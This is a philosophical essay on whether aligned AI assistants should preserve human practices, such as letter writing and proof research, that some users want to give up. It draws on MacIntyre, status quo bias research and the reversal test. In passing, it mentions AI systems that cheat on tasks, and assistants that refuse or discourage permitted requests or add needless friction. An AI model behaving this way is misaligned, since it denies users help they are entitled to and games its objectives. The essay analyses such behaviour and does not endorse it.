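# Should aligned AI preserve human practices that some people want to leave behind?

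## What is being asked, and what could an AI do?

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence that acts in line with human purposes and values. Most of the work concerns failures, such as a system that cheats on its task or pursues a goal its makers never intended. A different problem arises even when the system works as intended, because some people want to stop doing things that humans have done for a very long time. They may want to hand an activity to a machine, or to change their own minds and bodies so much that the old activities no longer suit them. An AI that serves human values has to respond to such wishes, and people who agree on every technical matter can still disagree about how it should respond.

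### What "aligned" leaves open

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) lists several things designers can align an AI with: instructions (what a person literally says), intentions (what the person meant), preferences (what the person would choose) and values (everything that people ought to promote). The first three can be misinformed, irrational or unethical, so an AI that serves them faithfully may still produce bad results. Many engineers have hoped that preferences could stand in for values, but *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) notes that philosophers increasingly doubt this.

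For this question, "aligned" has to mean that the AI understands what people ask, has no hidden aims, and tries to serve their values as well as their orders.

An assistant that carried out every instruction exactly would still reflect a position on whether to preserve human practices, because somebody decided that it should treat an instruction to give up a lifelong activity the same as an instruction to book a train. Many requests also leave open whether the person wants to keep a practice. Someone who asks how to deal with a pile of unanswered letters hasn't said whether they want to keep writing letters, but the assistant must still put some option first.

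### Practices and their internal goods

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers the most useful vocabulary for describing what people lose when they give up an activity. A practice, in his sense, is a complex activity that people carry on together, with its own standards and rewards that come from trying to meet them. *After Virtue* (MacIntyre, 1981) illustrates these rewards with an adult who wants to teach chess to a clever seven-year-old. The child has no wish to learn but badly wants candy, so the adult offers 50 cents' worth for a weekly game and another 50 cents' worth for a win. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat whenever cheating would work. MacIntyre hoped that the child would in time come to care about the special kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess itself offers. After that, cheating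 would defeat only the child's own purpose in playing.

Candy is an external good, as are money, prestige and status for adults, because there is always some other way to get them. The skill and the imagination are internal goods, which a person can have only by playing chess or a game very like it. MacIntyre also claimed that people learn to recognise internal goods by taking part, so anyone without the experience is a poor judge of them. That favours the testimony of chess players over that of people who never learned the game. A sceptic will answer that the players are also the people most attached to it.

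The two kinds of goods also differ in how people share them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* points out that the more money or fame one person has, the less there is for others, while a well-played game benefits the loser and the wider community of players, who can learn from it. The same article stresses how much a practice depends on other people. A beginner needs opponents, teachers and critics, and has to accept their standards, so nobody can become a grandmaster just by claiming to be one.

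MacIntyre was vague about where practices begin and end. He counted chess and farming as practices, but not tic-tac-toe or planting turnips. The vagueness matters for AI because a person who hands the turnip planting over to an AI may still be a farmer. MacIntyre's account gives people a reason to care whether a practice survives, but no reason to keep it from changing. The rules of chess have changed over the centuries, and he thought that the members of a tradition in good order keep arguing about how to improve it.

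Mathematics offers the same sort of internal goods, and they can come from failed attempts. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying at about the age of 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. He began with cubes, unaware that Euler had dealt with that case more than 200 years earlier. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), took the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and noticed that the new numbers rose by 6 each time. He then tried other powers and found that taking differences of *n*th powers *n* times always leaves the constant *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. None of this was new to mathematics. If a machine had simply given him Euler's proof, he would have had the result he wanted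 without learning any of it.

Replacement means handing a human activity to AI, so that people stop doing it or do it much less. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, argues that the more AI replaces valuable activity, the more it risks eroding human capacities, and she traces this to environments that make those capacities hard to cultivate. University work is one example. *Missing the point?* (2026), a University of Edinburgh blog post, applies MacIntyre's distinction between internal and external goods to students who use generative AI uncritically, and argues that they may still get the degree, an external good, but lose the intellectual formation and judgement that the work is meant to develop.

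Radical enhancement means raising human capacities far beyond their present range, for instance through genetic change or brain implants. It changes the person, who may then continue the old activities, transform them, or find them dull, whereas replacement takes the activity away and leaves the person unchanged.

### Three stances

When someone wants to leave a practice behind, an AI assistant can respond in roughly five ways. These form a scale, which a request to take over someone's personal letters can illustrate.

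| Act | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Declines to write the letters |
| Discourage | Argues that friends will miss the person's own words, then writes the letters if the person insists |
| Ask a question | Asks whether there are any letters the person would like to keep writing |
| Help | Writes the letters |
| Recommend | Suggests handing over the letters, perhaps before the person has thought of it |

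An AI with a conservative stance gives existing practices some weight in their own right. It might refuse to help someone leave a practice, but would more plausibly advise against leaving or make it slightly harder. An AI with a neutral stance favours neither leaving nor staying, so it would help someone give up handwriting as readily as it would help them write more letters by hand. An AI with a supportive stance treats the wish to leave as reason enough to help and works to make the departure succeed, for example by holding the person to their plan when they drift back to pen and paper. Recommending departure to people who never raised it goes beyond this supportive stance, because they have not expressed a wish to leave.

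An observer usually has to compare many conversations to tell which stance an assistant takes. Asking "are you sure?" is neutral if the assistant asks everyone who plans a large change, in whatever direction, but conservative if it asks only the people who want to stop a practice, however gently it does so.

### Four levels

A company can also take a stance at different levels, such as individual replies and product defaults, and may well take a different one at each. A single reply affects one person, who can argue back. A product default affects everyone who leaves the settings alone. For example, an email program that opens every message with a finished draft has all its users start by editing instead of writing, without giving any of them advice.

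The combined effect of millions of AI replies may also be something nobody chose. *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) gives a modest example from before the present AI systems. Students who went to a library shelf for one book used to find a better one beside it. When books and articles moved online, each person took the quicker route and stopped going to the shelves. This way of discovering things died out, although libraries for a time offered a "look around" feature on their websites.

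The fourth level is advice to a government. If a ministry asks an AI whether schools should keep teaching pupils to write essays unaided, the answer may affect the lives of children who never consulted the AI.

Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most technical research on alignment has imagined one person and one machine. They also argue that no technology used at scale is neutral about values, because it makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. An assistant could therefore be even-handed in every reply and still push a whole society toward particular outcomes. Commercial pressure adds to the difficulty. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) traces how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in a recommender system, then a count of daily active users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for the market, a measure that doesn't distinguish friendship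 from habitual scrolling.

Leaving a practice is different from ending it for others. A chess player who quits leaves others with one fewer opponent, while a school that drops chess may take away the teachers, the club and the next generation of players, including children who would have loved the game. The line is not sharp, though, because practices depend on cooperation, and enough individual departures can end a practice for people who wanted to stay.

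### Three cases

The first case is a person who asks an assistant to write all their personal letters from now on, including birthday notes, condolences and a long reply to an old friend. The stakes look low, and the person can start writing them again at any time. But letter writing is close to MacIntyre's blurred border between practices and other activities. It may be a practice, with standards of tact and candour that correspondents teach one another over years. Or it may be a chore within the practice of friendship, as planting turnips is within farming, in which case the person is giving up very little. The old friend has not been consulted and might have a view on which it is.

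The next person wants help planning a large, irreversible increase in their own cognitive capacity. MacIntyre's point about experience applies strongly here, since nobody with an ordinary mind has experienced the goods that the enhanced mind would enjoy. The person's reasons also matter. Some hope to keep pace with AI by merging with it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), doubts that this would work. A merger would mean rewiring the brain so thoroughly that it becomes unclear in what sense it is still the same person's brain, and the advantage might not last. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but then the human partner stopped adding anything. Alexander expects any similar period of advantage for human-AI hybrids to end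 before mergers become possible. If he is right, someone who wants enhancement to compete with AI would be making an irreversible change for a brief advantage or none. His argument does not apply to someone who wants enhancement to understand more.

The third case is a mathematics department that must decide whether to hand proof research to AI, which mathematicians are already disputing. In September 2026, a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reported a protest by Fields Medal winners. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other medallists (2026) accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many areas, but objected that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Supervisors often choose problems for the skills students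 will build by attempting them. A solution becomes part of mathematics through years of talks, simplification and teaching, and the medallists feared that a flood of machine results would break this exchange between people. They did not ask mathematicians to refuse AI, which they thought could also deepen and speed up real mathematical study.

Three months earlier, a group of mathematicians and scholars of mathematics had published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They insisted that mathematicians have a choice about whether and how to adopt AI. They also warned that hiring and funding may come to reward using AI for its own sake, which would disadvantage researchers who decline. A department's vote to hand over proof research would therefore release its willing members from that work, but also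 decide what its doctoral students can learn and which colleagues have a future there.

Other mathematicians think the alarm is misplaced. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he notes that mathematicians already build on theorems they have never fully understood, and he sees machine proofs as another tool. He adds that skills have become obsolete before. Finding longitude at sea once occupied great minds and attracted large rewards, and nobody mourns it now that satellites do the job. The comparison holds to the extent that mathematics exists to supply answers, since sailors wanted to know where they were. Gowers at 11 wanted a proof too, but he gained something from attempting it himself that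 a machine's proof could not have given him.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose response Proofs and Prompts published alongside Nguyen's, blames the profession itself. Universities have counted papers and citations for decades, he writes, and it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026), whose position is nearer the medallists', similarly argues that what machines now produce was always the residue of mathematical work, and that the economics of the field had rested on treating the residue as the product long before anyone trained a model. If they are right, part of what the department would hand over is a contest for external goods. It might give that up with few regrets, but it would be hard to do so and keep the rest.

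### Where the question comes from

Philosophers argued about much of this in the 2000s, when the subject was drugs and genes. Francis Fukuyama warned in 2002 that biotechnology could alter human nature, on which he thought human rights depend. Michael Sandel objected to the drive for mastery that he saw behind enhancement, and feared that it would crowd out gratitude for abilities that people had not made themselves. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord replied to such objections with the reversal test, which checks whether an objector merely prefers the present state of affairs. All sides were debating what people may do to themselves and what the law should permit, and did not have to decide how a machine should answer.

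In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested aligning AI with what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI would protect an existing practice only if those idealised wishes favoured it.

Openly conservative proposals followed around 2025. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, written with a Trump presidency in mind, presents alignment research to right-leaning readers as a way to preserve civilisation's fundamental values. The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI*, on AI that could match humans at most tasks, calls for "dynamic traditionalism" and for putting enduring goods ahead of endless growth. Both address a political camp, but people can take a conservative stance towards practices without belonging to one. MacIntyre, whose account of practices best supports that stance, began as a Marxist and remained hostile to capitalism. David Manheim and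 a co-author came closer to the question of how to design AI when they proposed that it should help communities maintain their norms and work through their own disputes.

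## Is wanting to keep existing practices a bias?

People who defend an old practice often struggle to say why it is better than what would replace it. They may prefer it only because it is the current practice, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. If this bias explains most of the attachment to handwritten letters or unaided proofs, an AI that gave weight to existing practices would repeat a common human error on a very large scale.

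### The evidence from experiments

*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports the best-known experiment. Knetsch gave coffee mugs to 76 students at the University of Victoria, who kept them at hand while they filled in a short questionnaire. He then offered each student a large Swiss chocolate bar in exchange, and anyone who wanted to trade only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. Another 87 students received the chocolate first and were then offered a mug, and a further 55 simply chose between the two. The share of students who preferred the mug depended on what they already owned. Of those with a free choice, 56% took the mug, while 89% of those who already had a mug kept it and only 10% of those who had started with chocolate traded it for a mug.

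The students may not have made a mistake. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, count a preference for the status quo as a bias only when it is inappropriate or irrational, and they point out that the students may have grown fond of what they had. Likewise, someone who loves writing letters because they have always written them is not making an error. It is an error to judge one arrangement better than another for everyone affected because it is the present one.

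A survey of Californian electricity customers found a preference for existing service that is harder to explain by fondness, since few people are fond of power cuts. Researchers asked customers with reliable service and customers with frequent interruptions to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

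Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found the same pattern in hypothetical choices. In one scenario, people imagined inheriting money and choosing among four investments. An investment became more popular when the description said that much of the money was already in it, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the scenarios in two rounds, with 311 and 316 American participants. The bias reappeared when people divided a road safety budget, chose investments or chose between jobs at different colleges. Describing a job as the participant's current one, rather than as an alternative to it, multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.8 to 4.9, depending on the college.

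In the remaining scenario, in which people chose the colour of a car they had ordered, Xiao and colleagues found little or no bias. They suggest that a buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer and knows exactly what will arrive, whereas a person who changes jobs may have to move house and make new friends, and may dislike the new job anyway. Some of the apparent bias in these experiments could therefore be ordinary caution that participants brought with them. Such caution can't explain all of it, since the bias also appeared where the description had ruled out the burdens of switching.

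Psychologists have proposed several other causes, most prominently loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they said that one programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they said that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% preferred it. People may therefore answer differently depending on whether an assistant describes handing over their letter-writing as losing a habit or as gaining three free hours.

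Xiao and colleagues also mention research on an unthinking assumption that whatever exists, or has existed for a long time, must be good. Old practices would benefit from that assumption more than almost anything else. But a version of the same thought is sensible, because many people have usually examined and accepted something that has worked for a long time. The experiments establish that status quo bias is common, but not whether a particular defender of letter writing has it.

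### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to find out. Their example is a safe and affordable method of raising everyone's intelligence. Critics had predicted that cleverer people would get bored more quickly, compete more fiercely and invent worse weapons, while supporters expected new cures and wiser decisions. Nobody could calculate who was right, so both sides relied on intuition, and an intuition may be biased. The test runs as follows:

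1. Identify the quantity that the proposal would change, such as average intelligence, and the direction of the change.
2. Ask those who expect bad overall consequences what they think of a change in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would be bad too, ask them why the present amount is better than either a little more or a little less.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

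A graph shows the reasoning behind this, with the quantity along the bottom and how good the consequences are up the side. A local optimum is a peak, where a small step either way leads downhill. A curve usually has only a few peaks, and at almost every other point a small step in one direction leads uphill. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present amount were at a peak, so Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on anyone who believes it is.

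*Normal Human Variation* (Kahane and Savulescu, 2015) strengthens the argument as it applies to biological traits. Evolution and the genetic lottery set the natural level of most human capacities, and neither process is guided by what people value. Kahane and Savulescu infer that there is usually some reason to raise or lower that level. The argument applies less well to practices, because their present form is partly the result of generations of people trying to improve them.

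A person can pass the test by accepting the reversed change. Sandel, for example, did not want parents to gain genetic control over their children, but he also seems to have thought that parents already had too much influence. The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, had a weaker position. It worried that much longer lives might be worth less and considered whether life expectancy had already risen too far, but said it would not favour shorter lives. It also said it didn't think the present lifespan was ideal, yet it never explained why both longer and shorter lives should be worse.

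### The double reversal test

Critics of enhancement might still say that changing anything brings costs and dangers. Bostrom and Ord answered with a story in which a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would agree that the population should take it. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will recover from the damage, keep the benefit of the therapy, and become cleverer than ever. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then poison the water or have brain surgery to stay as they are.

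Saying yes seems absurd. But if the answer is no, the people in the story end up where they would have been if they had taken the therapy without any poisoning. Bostrom and Ord argue that if that outcome is good, there is a strong case for the therapy in the real world, where nobody has poisoned the water.

The story separates two meanings of "status quo". One is the present level of intelligence, which people in the story protect when they take the therapy. The other is whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which they accept when they let their intelligence rise. In ordinary life the two coincide, so it is easy to mistake a preference for one for a preference for the other. The double test also requires an overall judgement, so people who refuse to poison the water have presumably already considered how schools would have to adapt and what else might go wrong.

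### Good reasons for staying put

Bostrom and Ord allow that keeping the status quo can be justified. They accept four kinds of reply to the simpler test, but they think none of them works as an argument against moderate increases in intelligence.

Evolution may have set the present amount of a trait. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because natural selection would have removed people whose hearts were much too large or too small. But this is a reason to keep the present amount only if the environment has stayed the same and evolution selected for something people care about. A sweet tooth helped when food was scarce but does harm where chocolate is always within reach. The argument fails for intelligence for similar reasons, since life on the savanna required no reading or algebra, and large brains were once hard to feed and dangerous at birth.

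Transition costs can also justify keeping an existing practice. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. Adding four inches to everyone's height wouldn't make sense either, since people have built their houses and cars for their current size and the extra height has no obvious benefit. Bostrom and Ord reply that raising intelligence would bring permanent benefits for a one-time transition cost.

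The third reply appeals to risk. Even a society that could be better may sensibly stay as it is if a change could bring either a small gain or a disaster. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify staying, though, because the results may also be better than anyone expects. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could hardly have foreseen poetry, music or humour. Greater intelligence might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics.

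Finally, some philosophers hold a person-affecting ethics, under which we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but have no general duty to create better-off people. A very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which would not benefit the original person. Bostrom and Ord concede that this makes radical enhancement of existing people more problematic, but they point out that children also change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

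### What the critics say

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, accused them in 2007 of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already optimal and endorsing enhancement. He also objected to where they put the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to show that the threat is real, he argued, so people who decline a speculative future shouldn't have to justify themselves. He compared the demand for justification to creationists' demand that biologists prove evolution beyond doubt. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, finds the comparison unfair because biologists have overwhelming evidence, which creationists are trying to get round, while opponents of enhancement have no such evidence. The charge of a false choice is also too strong, because someone can believe that the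 present is far from optimal and still oppose a change because its drawbacks or risks are too great.

Nordmann's other objection is stronger. He said that human beings live in a particular historical situation and are not collections of parameters that someone could optimise one at a time. Take height as an example. Suppose that each extra inch brings a benefit *b*, but each inch away from the height people have built for, in either direction, does harm *c*. Growing an inch then changes things by *b* − *c*, and shrinking an inch by −*b* − *c*. If *c* is larger than *b*, both results are negative, so the present height is a local optimum, whatever it happens to be. Such optima appear wherever people have arranged everything else around the present amount, as they have around most old practices.

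A defender of the test can answer that people will rebuild their houses in time, so *c* eventually disappears while *b* continues. Much then depends on how large the costs are and how long they last. Christian Weidemann argued in 2009 that weighing such costs against the benefits may be the real practical question about many enhancements, and that the double reversal test obscures this question. The water story has a weakness here, because its people can keep their old intelligence only through poison or surgery. Their refusal shows that becoming cleverer is better than being poisoned, but becoming cleverer might still be slightly worse than staying the same without such harm. Replacing the poison with a harmless pill repairs the story, and most people would probably still refuse the pill. They might take it to avoid a change with smaller benefits than intelligence.

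Clarke thinks that the test needs modifying, that it is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors believed, and that opponents of enhancement can meet the burden of proof in a way the inventors overlooked. He is unpersuaded by the example of the *Australopithecus* tribe. He grants that greater intelligence would probably have helped its members live longer, but he sees no good reason to think they would have been happier, since people in pre-industrial groups with uncomplicated lives seem at least as happy as people in industrial societies.

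Placing the burden of proof on people who want to keep a practice raises another problem. If MacIntyre is right that only players recognise the internal goods of chess, a player may be unable to explain them to an outsider, so failure to explain them is weak evidence of bias.

Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, objects that the test treats loss aversion as a problem of wording, when losses really do hurt people more than equal gains please them. Bostrom and Ord, who partly anticipated this objection, agree that people's feelings about a change count among its consequences, but warn that people overestimate how long those feelings will last.

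### Three hours of letters

We can apply the test to the person who wants an assistant to write their letters, because time spent on letters can be measured. Suppose they now spend three hours a week on letters, AI drafts would reduce this to two, and a friend thinks this would be a pity. We then ask the friend whether four hours would be better than three. If the friend says yes, they show no sign of status quo bias, although they may be wrong about letters. If the friend thinks four would be too many, they have to explain why three is about right.

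The friend might say that the letter writer has settled on three hours over many years. This is the argument from adaptation, and it is stronger here than for intelligence, because the letter writer chose the amount with their own happiness in mind, whereas evolution did not shape human intelligence to make people happy. But they settled on three hours when a letter took an hour to write and nobody else could write it. Now that the alternative takes almost no effort, the old balance may be out of date, like our evolved taste for sugar. Transition costs don't help the friend's case much either, since a change would do little more than puzzle a few correspondents. The risk is also low, because the letter writer can go back to three hours next week.

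For the double test, suppose instead that an old friend moves abroad to a place without a telephone, which would raise the letter writer's time on letters from three hours a week to five. The letter writer uses AI drafts to keep the total at three. After a year the friend comes home, and with the drafts the total would now fall to one hour. Should the letter writer give up the drafts to get back to three? If they would rather keep the drafts, they have a reason to use them even if nobody moves abroad. If they would gladly give them up, their attachment to three hours was more than inertia.

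In the original case, the person wanted the assistant to write all their letters, which is a larger change. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less definite for very large changes, because a wide range of amounts is more likely to contain a peak. Going from three hours to none, unlike going from three to two, also means that the person no longer writes letters at all.

### When there is nothing to turn up or down

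Birch points out that the reversal test requires a quantity that varies continuously, and many decisions about practices don't involve one. If a mathematics department stops training students to find proofs, it is hard to say what the opposite change would be. Birch adds that more and less of something can be bad for different reasons. For example, enhancing people's abilities might threaten equality, while deliberately reducing them would be unjust. This alone doesn't defeat the test, which only requires an explanation for rejecting both changes, and that explanation can have two parts. But it does mean that someone who rejects both isn't necessarily irrational.

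One could try to save the test by applying it to the number of people who keep up a practice, such as students who learn to prove theorems unaided, since that number can rise or fall by one. But the practice may collapse below a certain number, and nobody knows exactly what that number is. Someone who thinks that adding a few students would make little difference but losing a few might end the practice has a good reason to resist the loss. This is the argument from risk, which the test allows.

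It is harder to tell whether a preference is a bias when it rests on history. Xiao and colleagues retell a story from Samuelson and Zeckhauser about a small German town that had to move to make way for a mine. The authorities offered to build a new town at their own expense and presented several plans. The townspeople chose one much like the old layout, which had grown up over centuries and was unlikely to be efficient. Psychologists cite this as an example of status quo bias, and it may be. But the townspeople may also have wanted their new town to continue the old one, and efficiency alone could not have given them that.

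The same is true of a thirty-year correspondence between two friends. Its value to them comes partly from the earlier letters, and an assistant's letters would not continue that history, even if they were better written. Bostrom and Ord mention the idea that the value of an outcome may depend on how it came about, but they mostly set it aside to discuss consequences. Philosophers such as G. A. Cohen and Jacob Nebel have argued that the existence of a valuable thing is itself a reason to keep it. Someone who holds that view can reject change in either direction without claiming that the present is optimal. They may be mistaken, but showing that would take an argument about value.

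### Is there a bias towards the new?

Bostrom and Ord noticed that their opponents could accuse them of "a contrary bias in favor of the new." The reversal test can't detect this bias because it identifies only people who reject change in both directions, so somebody who welcomes every new device will always pass. A matching check would be to imagine that the new arrangement was the old one. Suppose machines had written people's letters for a century. An enthusiast for AI drafts who would then recommend that people start writing their own, simply because it was a change, has a bias towards novelty.

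There is some evidence of a bias toward the new, but it is much weaker than the evidence of a bias toward the status quo. *Biases in bioethics*, a 2023 review, describes a "progress bias" and an "extension bias", the habit of thinking that more is better, such as believing that more intelligence must be better than a normal amount. *Cognitive biases as interrupters in evidence based practice decision-making* reports a 2024 survey in which leaders of medical libraries named the biases they saw most often in their colleagues. Status quo bias and a reluctance to abandon past investments came top, and novelty bias came third. The survey recorded the leaders' impressions of their colleagues and did not measure mistakes, so neither paper offers evidence comparable to Knetsch's experiment with students and mugs.

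Supporters of enhancement often appeal to history instead. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, a 2014 paper, notes that some countries once banned coffee, which also sharpens the mind, and that people later accepted it. It argues from this that present resistance to enhancement may come partly from novelty alone. But people remember coffee because it turned out well. Americans who distrusted the radium water sold as a health tonic in the 1920s were also resisting something new, and they were right to.

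With AI, commercial interest may matter more than psychology. A company that earns money when people hand over more of their work to AI has a reason to present every handover as progress. This could lead even naturally cautious users to act as if they had a bias toward novelty.

### Testing an assistant

A company could apply the reversal test to its own AI with pairs of requests that differ only in direction. For example, a person might want to cut letter writing from three hours a week to two, or raise it to four. If the assistant discourages both changes, its designers have to explain why. They might have a good reason, such as giving the user time to consider other options before a step they can't undo. But the behaviour might also be unintended, since language models can have an omission bias, a preference for doing nothing.

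This check would catch a bias against change that a simple comparison of leavers and joiners misses. An assistant that asks everyone "are you sure?" is neutral between leaving and joining, but it makes every change a little harder than staying put. Over millions of users, that could preserve many habits that nobody especially values.

Passing the test proves much less. An assistant that urged everyone to write more letters would pass, because it would welcome a change in one direction, and so would an assistant that urged everyone to write fewer. Either could still be a nuisance that had no business giving such advice. A failed test shows that somebody still needs to give a reason for keeping the practice. It doesn't support encouraging people to leave, because the person who wants to leave may still be wrong about what they will miss.

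How much explanation the designers owe depends on the request. If the assistant hesitates over a large and permanent change to someone's mind, its designers can cite the risk and the doubt about whether the same person would be there to enjoy the result. They can offer very little justification if it argues with a user who wants to spend one hour less on letters.

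## Can a practice be worth keeping when something better could replace it?

Someone can want letter writing to survive without claiming that letters are the best way to keep in touch. They could argue that letter writing is valuable and already exists, and that this is a reason to keep it even if something slightly better could replace it. Or they could argue that an old practice may be useful in ways nobody has noticed, so people are poor judges of whether a replacement is better. The second argument weakens as people learn more, while the first holds even for someone who knows all the facts.

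### Cohen's statue

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. He remained a socialist, and the conservatism he defended was an attitude to valuable things rather than a political party.

One of Cohen's examples is a person who destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a somewhat better one. The world then contains a little more beauty, but Cohen thought the person had still mistreated the first statue by regarding it as a mere container for beauty. He made the same point with numbers. Suppose a museum can either add a work worth 5 units without losing anything, or destroy a work worth 5 to make room for one worth 10. Both choices leave the museum 5 units better off, so someone who wants only to maximise value will not care which it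 makes. Cohen thought they should care, because only the second choice destroys something.

Cohen argues that a thing that is valuable in itself deserves to be cherished, and that nobody cherishes a thing if they would see no reason to regret its destruction. He concludes that people who care only about the amount of value fail to cherish things that deserve it, because they have no reason to regret a loss that a replacement makes up for. He also noticed that a person can sensibly promise to value something until a better one comes along, but can't promise to cherish it on those terms.

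The first step is the easiest to doubt. A utilitarian can agree that Bob should keep a painting he loves, because losing it would make him unhappy. Cohen thought the loss would be regrettable even if nobody was attached to the painting. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that people's judgements about his examples fit ordinary theories of value just as well as they fit his, although it also constructs a new case that would support his view. The disagreement matters less for practices than for paintings. A painting can survive when nobody cares about it, but a practice exists only while people carry it on, and at least some of them usually care about it.

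### Scheffler on valuing and tradition

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, distinguishes believing that something is valuable from valuing it oneself, which involves being attached to it. Most people believe that many things are valuable, such as foreign literatures they will never read, without being attached to them. Someone who values an antique rug that has been in the family for generations has reasons to look after it that other people lack, and that they themselves don't have for other rugs just as fine. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, explains that this favours what exists because, on Scheffler's view, people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with, and nobody is acquainted with a replacement that doesn't exist yet.

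Someone who loves writing letters therefore has a reason to keep writing them that a neighbour who never wrote one does not have. A personal AI assistant could act on this view by finding out what its user is attached to, without any theory of which practices matter.

Scheffler also asked why anyone should follow a tradition. God and the Good Life's *Scheffler*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, reprints long passages of his answer. The puzzle is that having done something in the past can't by itself be a reason to do it again, and people could act on the values a tradition stands for, such as liberty or kindness, without the tradition. Scheffler gave seven other reasons to follow one. For example, traditions help people coordinate, save them from deciding everything afresh, and store experience. People may also follow a tradition out of loyalty to particular people who cared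 about it, or because it has become part of who they are.

He also observed that people can return to a place they have made their home, but not to a moment in time, so "we are all homeless in time". In his view, someone who orders the same coffee at the same café every morning claims a small piece of each day as their own. A person who writes letters every Sunday afternoon may get something similar from it, and an assistant that took over the letters would free the afternoon but end the routine. Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, objects that such reasons explain why people follow traditions but are not enough to show that they are right to value tradition for its own sake.

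None of this requires people to keep a practice exactly as it is. Scheffler (2009) says in *Immigration and the significance of culture* that attempts to stop a culture from changing are misdirected, but he thinks people can legitimately preserve the creative extension of the practices they inherited.

### Is this only status quo bias?

*Against Conservatism About Value* dismisses Cohen's principle as status quo bias turned into a theory. If experiments show that people overrate what they already have, we should distrust the feeling that existing things deserve special protection, however carefully a philosopher states it.

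Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, accepts part of this charge. Cohen had denied that the reversal test applied to him, saying that Bostrom and Ord were concerned only with consequences. Nebel thinks Cohen's principle does support a bias towards the status quo, but that good reasons sometimes make this bias rational. Unlike Bostrom and Ord, he does not define status quo bias as irrational. Someone who opposes both more and less human intelligence can reply that either change would damage an existing way of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defence, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the damage.

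Two of his cases show where the principle applies. In the Bible, God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him twice as many animals and ten new children. Job still has reason to wish that his first children had lived. In the other case, a genie offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without expense or disruption, and drivers will wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Parliament seems to have no reason to refuse, because driving on the left is not valuable in itself.

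Practices contain elements of both kinds. In letter writing, the custom of starting with "Dear" is much like driving on the left, while a thirty-year correspondence between two friends is closer to Job's family.

A critic can answer that children have interests of their own and practices don't. In his later paper, Nebel considers how to decide what deserves conservation. Cohen's principle seems to cover too much, because a sandcastle is valuable but nobody has reason to preserve it for ever. It also protects the wrong thing after a loss. Suppose that All Souls, the Oxford college Cohen loved, turned itself into a Christian rock label. Once the label had some value, Cohen's principle would give people a reason to keep it, but none to bring the old college back. Similarly, after twenty years of AI correspondence, the principle would protect that correspondence rather than the human correspondence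 it had replaced.

Nebel proposes that we have reason to preserve things worth caring about for their own sake when preservation is good for them. He suggests that it is good for a friendship to continue, but not necessarily good for a sandcastle to last indefinitely. This requires that friendships, and presumably practices, can themselves be better or worse off, as people can. Nebel is inclined to think they can, but many philosophers would disagree.

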